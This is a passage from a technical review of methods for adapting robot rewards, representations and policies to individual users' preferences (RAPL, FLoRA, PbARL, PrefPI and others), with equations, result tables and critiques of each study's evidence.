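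Other work improves how a robot uses features it already has. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing encoder and fits each person's weights to their rankings of several trajectories. If the robot chooses the most informative trajectories to show, it chooses ones that it currently scores equally. A robot that has nearly learned that user B cares only about the laptop will therefore show B several paths at the same distance from it, and B will see no improvement even though the robot's estimate is getting better.

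Their method, CMA-ES-IG, starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the feature space and repeats these steps:

1. Draw many candidates from the distribution.
2. Sort them into clusters and show the person the centre of each, so that the options look clearly different.
3. Move the distribution towards the options that the person ranked highest.

Users taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a social robot to make expressive gestures, and they preferred this method to the alternatives for finding the behaviour they wanted. Unlike in SIRL's study, participants watched a real robot's behaviour change. The study didn't compare ways of learning the features, so it doesn't show whether aligned features would help more.

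Similarity-style training can also transfer rewards to new robots rather than new people. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) studies whether a reward learned from videos of some robot bodies works for a different one. In one method, a person ranks three videos, and the encoder is trained to treat the best two as similar and the worst as different.

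This brings preferences back into the encoder. If someone who wants the mug high ranks heights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order, the method pulls 0.2 towards 0.9, although 0.2 is much closer to 0.1. Such an encoder may suit the person who gave the ranking but work poorly for everyone else. In the methods Mattson and colleagues tried, human feedback often helped rewards transfer to a new body, but the results were still worse than those of methods trained only on high-quality demonstrations.

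None of these methods gives D a feature for speed if the encoder lacks one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which lets the user add one by speaking. After each correction, a language model edits the robot's list of features. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model checks whether any current feature covers the complaint and, if not, writes code for a new one that measures distance from the laptop. It then broadens the feature to all electronics and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a bowl. FLEX uses demonstrations to set the weight of each remaining feature.

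All three kinds of edit seem to matter. An earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 in a simulated navigation task where a feature was missing, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). It scored 0.59 when the robot had the right feature but defined it too narrowly. FLEX consistently earned higher rewards than the other editing methods in the experiments, which included a real robot and corrections in people's own words.

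A single sentence from D might therefore do what 1,000 similarity questions answered by other people could not, but only if D notices that the robot is slow and says so.

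## Representations and policies fitted to one person

User D could also correct the robot without describing the problem, by watching fast and slow trips and choosing the fast ones. Some methods use one person's choices to adapt a pretrained robot to that person alone, rather than looking for features that serve everyone. RAPL adapts the encoder that turns camera images into features, PbARL adjusts the actions that a finished policy produces, and PrefPI retrains the policy. Users share the pretrained robot in each case, but it's less clear whether the robot can reuse anything it learns from one user for the next.

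### Fitting an image encoder to one user

SIRL's encoder works from positions and angles, but many robots must find useful features in camera images. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) start with a network pretrained to classify photographs. They replace its last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers per image, and train only that layer on the user's feedback. They call the method Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL).

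The user ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst. RAPL treats the best video, τ₁, as a reference and assumes that the second-best, τ₂, resembles it more than the worst, τ₃, does. If d is the distance between two videos according to the encoder, the model gives this ordering a probability of

exp(−d(τ₁, τ₂)) / [exp(−d(τ₁, τ₂)) + exp(−d(τ₁, τ₃))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model with negative distances in place of rewards. Training adjusts the encoder to make the user's rankings as probable as possible.

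The encoder therefore needs to keep only what affects this user's rankings. In the simplest case, it could describe each video with a single number, the user's reward. The best video would then always be closer to the second-best than to the worst, so the encoder would agree with every ranking. For user A, that number would be the mug's height, and the encoder would discard the distance from the laptop.

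### Comparing videos with optimal transport

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. The frames of the robot's video are like piles of earth, and the frames of a preferred video are like holes of the same total size. The work of moving earth from a pile to a hole is the amount moved times the distance between them, and d is the least total work needed to fill all the holes.

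Suppose the encoder's only feature is the mug's height and each video has two frames, so each frame holds half the earth. The mug's height is 0.2 and 0.9 in the robot's frames, and 0.1 and 0.5 in the preferred video's frames.

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Match 0.2 with 0.1, and 0.9 with 0.5 | ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Match 0.2 with 0.5, and 0.9 with 0.1 | ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.55 |

The first plan is cheaper, so the distance is 0.25. In longer videos, a frame can divide its earth between several others. The general problem is to choose amounts μ(t, t′) that minimise

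Σ c(t, t′) × μ(t, t′),

where c(t, t′) is the distance between frame t of one video and frame t′ of the other, and every frame must send or receive exactly its share. RAPL solves a slightly smoothed version, which is much faster to compute.

The same plan supplies the reward. The reward for each frame of the robot's video is the negative of that frame's share of the cost, which gives −0.05 for the first frame and −0.20 for the second. Most of the penalty therefore falls on the moment when the mug is too high. RAPL needs no separate reward network, so all the user's rankings go towards training the encoder, but it does need preferred videos for comparison. In the simulated tests, it had ten expert videos and used the one closest to the robot's attempt.

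The calculation ignores the order of the frames. A robot that lowered the mug from 0.5 to 0.1 would match the preferred video perfectly, even if the user wanted the mug raised. RAPL can therefore detect a preference only if it is visible in individual frames. User D's preference might be, because in videos of equal length, a faster trip leaves more frames in which the mug has already arrived. A dislike of jerky movements would be harder to detect.

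### Simulated users and a new robot body

The first tests used simulated users, which were programs that ranked videos by a fixed reward. In a simple two-dimensional world, a robot pushed objects to a goal. One user's reward favoured staying out of a forbidden zone, and another's favoured pushing the objects together instead of one at a time. Tian and colleagues repeated the second task with a simulated Franka arm, then made it harder by adding clutter. In the cluttered version, the reward favoured pushing only the rectangular blocks together, regardless of colour.

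| Task | Success with RAPL, 150 rankings |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the zone | about 80% |
| Pushing objects together | about 60% |
| Pushing objects together, Franka arm | about 70% |
| The same with clutter | about 65% |

These results were about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. In the two Franka tasks, none of the alternatives had a success rate much above 10%. These included an ordinary reward model trained on the same 150 rankings, and optimal transport with encoders that had not been trained on the user's rankings. With less data, RAPL still succeeded in the first Franka task about 58% of the time with 50 rankings and 45% with 25.

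The comparison with the ordinary reward model isn't quite fair, because that model didn't receive the ten expert videos. Giving it the videos as extra examples of preferred behaviour might have narrowed the gap. Doubling its rankings to 300 helped only slightly. All the policies received the exact positions of the objects, so these tests measured the quality of the reward, not whether a policy could act on images.

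RAPL's reward transferred well to other robot bodies. With an encoder trained on rankings of Franka arm videos, it trained a Kuka arm about as well as the true reward did, while the alternatives had little success. In the two-dimensional world, an encoder trained on videos of a short robot also worked for a longer one, which succeeded about 80% of the time. The short robot succeeded 60% of the time, probably because its size made it hard to keep the objects together.

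But the Kuka's user had exactly the same reward as the Franka's, so the encoder only had to disregard the arm's appearance. Different details matter to a new user with different preferences. In the cluttered task, a good encoder for the first user discards colour. That encoder would be useless to someone who wants plates stacked by colour, an example Tian and colleagues give. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, encoders trained on preferences, including one trained on a single person's preferences, often served other users no better than a random encoder.

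A developer can easily undo the damage in RAPL, because only the last layer of the image network changes. Each user could have their own last layer. The second user would then start with the same general image features as the first, but would gain nothing from the first user's rankings.

### Twenty rankings on a real robot

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL on a real Franka arm. For each of three tasks, they trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing the task. For example, the policy might pick up a cup by its handle or put a finger inside it. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day, so they asked for only 20 and used RAPL's reward to produce 200 more automatically.

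They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on rankings without reinforcement learning. For a preferred sequence of actions a⁺ and a rejected one a⁻, it maximises

log σ(α × [log(π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻))]),

where π₀ is the original policy and α is a positive constant. This makes the preferred actions more probable, and the rejected ones less probable, than they were under the original policy.

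The user graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 different arrangements of each task. The table shows the share graded good. "Ordinary" means that a standard reward model produced the extra rankings.

| Task | Original policy | Ordinary, 20 rankings | Ordinary, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, held by the handle | 20% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
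| Fork, held by the handle and put down gently | 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Bag of chips, held by the edges | 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

RAPL and the hand-labelled rankings both averaged 67%, the basis for the claim that RAPL needs five times less human preference data. The saving looks real, but "five times" is a rough estimate, because 70% and 80% differ by only one or two of the 15 attempts and RAPL did worse with the fork. The RAPL policy also trained on twice as many rankings as the hand-labelled one, although a person supplied only 20 of the labels behind them.

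The experiment provides little evidence about differences between people, because hardly anyone wants a robot to put its finger in their water or crush their chips. One corrected policy might have suited nearly everybody. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) provides further evidence that preferences are an efficient way to adapt such policies. It compared DPO with three related methods on real cloth-folding tasks, and preference training consistently did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

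### Losing the task while learning the style

Adapting a robot to one person can make it worse at the task itself. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated robot that has learned to close a drawer and a new user who wants it to work from the right-hand side. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole reward model on 200 synthetic comparisons, it gave high rewards only to a narrow set of states on the right. A policy trained on that reward might push the table from the right and leave the drawer open. The comparisons were between closing the drawer from the right and closing it from the left, so they did little to preserve the reward for closing it.

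FLoRA prevents much of this by freezing the original reward model and adding a small correction. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the new layer computes

Wx + BAx,

where A and B are thin matrices and only they change during training. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 numbers, while A and B together have 8,192 at the size Marta and colleagues used. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged at first.

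In the drawer task, FLoRA's combined reward for the original task and the new style averaged 19% higher than with the alternatives. It often needed fewer than 100 comparisons, though programs rather than people answered them. The correction can still change rewards in states that the user never judged. But the developer can remove it completely before the next user, which is possible after ordinary fine-tuning only if someone has kept a copy of the original.

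### Adjusting the actions of a frozen policy

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, freeze the policy instead. Their method, PbARL, places a small network between the policy and the robot's motors. First, it trains a reward model on one user's preference queries. It then trains the small network in four steps, which it repeats for many recorded states:

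1. The frozen policy proposes ten actions, ordered from most to least probable.
2. An action encoder modifies each of them.
3. The user's reward model ranks the modified actions.
4. Training adjusts the encoder so that the policy's order matches the user's order.

If the policy ranks a fast spoon movement highest but a cautious user prefers a slow one, the encoder can align the two rankings by converting the policy's top-ranked action into a slower one. After training, the robot passes every action through the encoder and no longer needs the reward model.

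Other parts of the training loss are meant to preserve the original skill. One asks a second network to predict the robot's next state from the modified action, so the modified action has to carry information about what the original one did. Another penalises changes to the action. For an action a and its modified version ā, this penalty is

‖a − ā‖² + max(0, ε − ‖a − ā‖²), with ε = 1.

As printed, this is the larger of ‖a − ā‖² and 1, so the encoder can change an action without increasing the penalty until the squared change exceeds 1. Within that range, preserving the task depends on the other terms, probably mostly on the next-state prediction.

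### Three simulated users and eight real ones

Wang and colleagues tested PbARL on simulated feeding, drinking and scratching. The simulated users differed in how heavily they penalised six factors, including speed, force and spilled food. A "cautious" user penalised speed four times as heavily as an "impatient" one. Each simulated user answered 5,000 queries per task, which would take a person four to seven hours at three to five seconds per query.

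The table averages the results for the cautious, impatient and neutral users. "Fine-tuned" means that reinforcement learning changed the whole policy to suit the user's learned reward.

| | Feeding | Drinking | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success, original policy | 90% | 79% | 73% |
| Task success, fine-tuned | 72% | 65% | 54% |
| Task success, PbARL | 85% | 74% | 69% |
| Preference reward, original policy | 13.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
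| Preference reward, fine-tuned | 47.2 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Preference reward, PbARL | 53.8 | 50.5 | 47.8 |

PbARL reduced task success by two to eight percentage points for each user, while fine-tuning reduced it by 11 to 22. A third method, which learned mostly from scratch, succeeded in at most 42% of attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to too few answers, since the method had originally used 50,000.

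The preference rewards are less reliable than the success rates because they come from the same learned reward model used to train the policies. A policy can exploit that model's mistakes, as Tien and colleagues' feeding robot did. The simulator could calculate each user's true costs, and reporting those would have been a better test.

The user study avoids this problem because people judged the robot themselves. Eight participants, six men and two women with an average age of 28, sat in front of a real Kinova Jaco arm that fed them with a spoon. Each gave ten answers after experiencing pairs of movements and 190 after watching videos. The researchers trained a separate reward model and action encoder for each person. Each participant then tried the original policy, a fine-tuned one and PbARL three times each, in random order.

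Participants rated PbARL higher than both alternatives for satisfaction and for how personalised it felt (p < 0.01). They found the fine-tuned policy more personalised than the original but not significantly more satisfying. For example, the fine-tuned policy slowed down for cautious people but sometimes stopped the spoon too far from the mouth.

This is unusually good evidence because real people judged a real robot that had learned from their own answers. It also shows 200 answers can be enough to make a noticeable difference. But no participant tried a policy trained for someone else. If most participants wanted a slower spoon, a single slower policy could have received the same ratings. A blind test in which participants also tried each other's policies would have shown how much of the benefit came from personalisation.

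### Reaching behaviour the original policy lacked

PbARL changes actions that the original policy proposes, and the real-robot version of RAPL mostly chooses between habits that the policy already has. Neither is likely to help user C if every demonstration carried the mug at shoulder height. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, try to reach such behaviour gradually, without new demonstrations. Each round has three steps:

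1. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and the user picks the ones they like best. In most tests, this is the top 40%.
2. The policy learns to move in two modes. The preferred mode trains on the user's recent picks, and the general mode trains on all successful attempts so far.
3. A technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the modes, and the resulting policy makes the next batch.

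The policy generates movements by gradually refining random noise. At each refinement, guidance replaces the general mode's output v_g with

v_g + w × (v_p − v_g),

where v_p is the preferred mode's output and w is the strength of the guidance. With w = 1, the robot just imitates the user's picks. Suppose the general mode lifts a cube to 10 cm on average, the preferred mode lifts it to 12 cm, and both vary around their averages in the same way. With w = 5, the strength used for the large model described below, the new average would be 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 cm. Real gains are less predictable, because guidance acts on short stretches of movement and the robot still has to complete the task.

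Rho and colleagues prove that stronger guidance never makes the average attempt less preferred if both modes fit their data perfectly. For example, when the user picks the better of two random attempts, an attempt that is better than a fraction F of the robot's attempts wins with probability F. Guidance multiplies the probability that the robot makes that attempt by a factor proportional to Fʷ, where w is the guidance strength. With w = 1, the factor for an attempt at the 90th percentile is 1.8 times the factor for a median one. With w = 5, it is about 19 times as large.

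The robot's ability to do something new depends on the network continuing a trend beyond its data, as in the 20 cm example, and on repeated rounds. An attempt that is rare in one round can be common in the next, which gives the user something better to pick. The proof doesn't explain how new behaviour arises, since multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

### How far PrefPI can move a robot

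The main tests used π0.5, the large model that often did not follow preferences added to its instructions. On a real arm, it first needed 100 demonstrations to learn to put a cube on a plate. Three rounds of 50 attempts then raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and three more rounds raised it only to 20.4 cm. In a separate test, five rounds of 30 attempts cut the average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. In another, the robot learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Task success stayed above 90% in most rounds.

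The simulated results were more mixed. Over ten rounds of 40 attempts, the robot became 25% to 38% faster. It lifted a bowl 65% higher within 320 attempts and pushed a plate 106% farther within 200. The success rate usually stayed above 90% in the early rounds, but seeking larger changes reduced it by 20% to 30%.

Rho and colleagues also used smaller policies to compare PrefPI with other methods. PrefPI changed the robot's behaviour more than the other methods did in two of three tasks. In the third, where the robot had to take a longer detour before lifting an object, PrefPI's success rate fell to roughly 30%. A method that learned a reward model did better on both detour and success, though it used about twice as many attempts. When the original policy already produced the preferred behaviour fairly often, imitating the user's picks worked about as well as PrefPI.

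The original policy in the failed detour task had almost no variety. Over 250 attempts, its detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of just 0.022 cm. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained two versions of π0.5 on 100 synthetic demonstrations each, with the same average lifting height but different ranges:

| Heights in the demonstrations | Height reached with PrefPI | Task success |
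|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 cm | about 20 cm | about 50% |
| 12.5 to 17.5 cm | about 24 cm | above 85% |

Demonstrations from a varied group of people might therefore help a new user even if nobody in the group has exactly the same preferences as that user. This result is the closest these experiments come to evidence about transfer between users, although programs rather than people generated the variety and the two policies differed only in height.

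The preferences tested with PrefPI were also simple, since higher, faster or farther was always better. In simulation, a program ranked the attempts by measuring them. A person might instead want the cube at a height of exactly 15 cm. PrefPI could in principle handle this because the user picks again in every round and could choose lower attempts once the robot went too high. With strong guidance, though, the robot might overshoot in both directions.

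### What each new user costs

The table compares results from real robots, except for PbARL's loss of task success and PrefPI's lowest success rate, which come from simulation. RAPL's real-robot tests recorded only whether the user liked the behaviour, so they don't show how much task skill the robot lost.

| | RAPL | PbARL | PrefPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | 20 rankings of three videos | 200 pairs of movements | 150 attempts for height or speed |
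| Movements to watch | 60 | 400 | 150 |
| What the robot trains for each user | Last layer of the image encoder, then the policy | Reward model and action encoder | Much of the policy, in every round |
| Task success lost | Not measured separately | 2 to 8 points in simulation | Little in most real rounds, but success fell to about 30% in one simulated task |
| Learning reused from earlier users | None | None | None |

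RAPL requires the least viewing, but the tasks and preferences differ too much to rank the methods by these numbers. Watching 150 of PrefPI's speed trials would take roughly 40 minutes at 11 to 20 seconds each, plus the time to reset the cube.

PrefPI requires the most computation to retrain. Each simulated round with π0.5 updated 467 million parameters, 13.7% of the model, for 3,000 steps. PbARL's network is far smaller, but it trained for 15 million steps, nearly as many as the 16 million used to train the original policy. PbARL's steps reuse recorded data, so they should be much less demanding. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and guides it with a preference model trained on moments when a person intervened. *TacStyle* (2026) also adapts a policy's style while it is in use, through prompts such as "close gently".

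Every method in the table resets to the same starting point for each new user. This is a sensible precaution, because changes made for one user could easily conflict with what another wants. If the robot had spent three rounds learning to lift the cube higher for one user, someone who wanted it low would probably need extra rounds to undo that learning.

Attempts made for earlier users could still be worth keeping. PrefPI's general mode trains on all successful attempts, so a developer could pool those made for many users, high and low, and give the next user a more varied policy to start from. To test this, a developer could adapt the robot to ten people, then compare how many judgements an eleventh person must give when starting from the pooled policy and from the original one.
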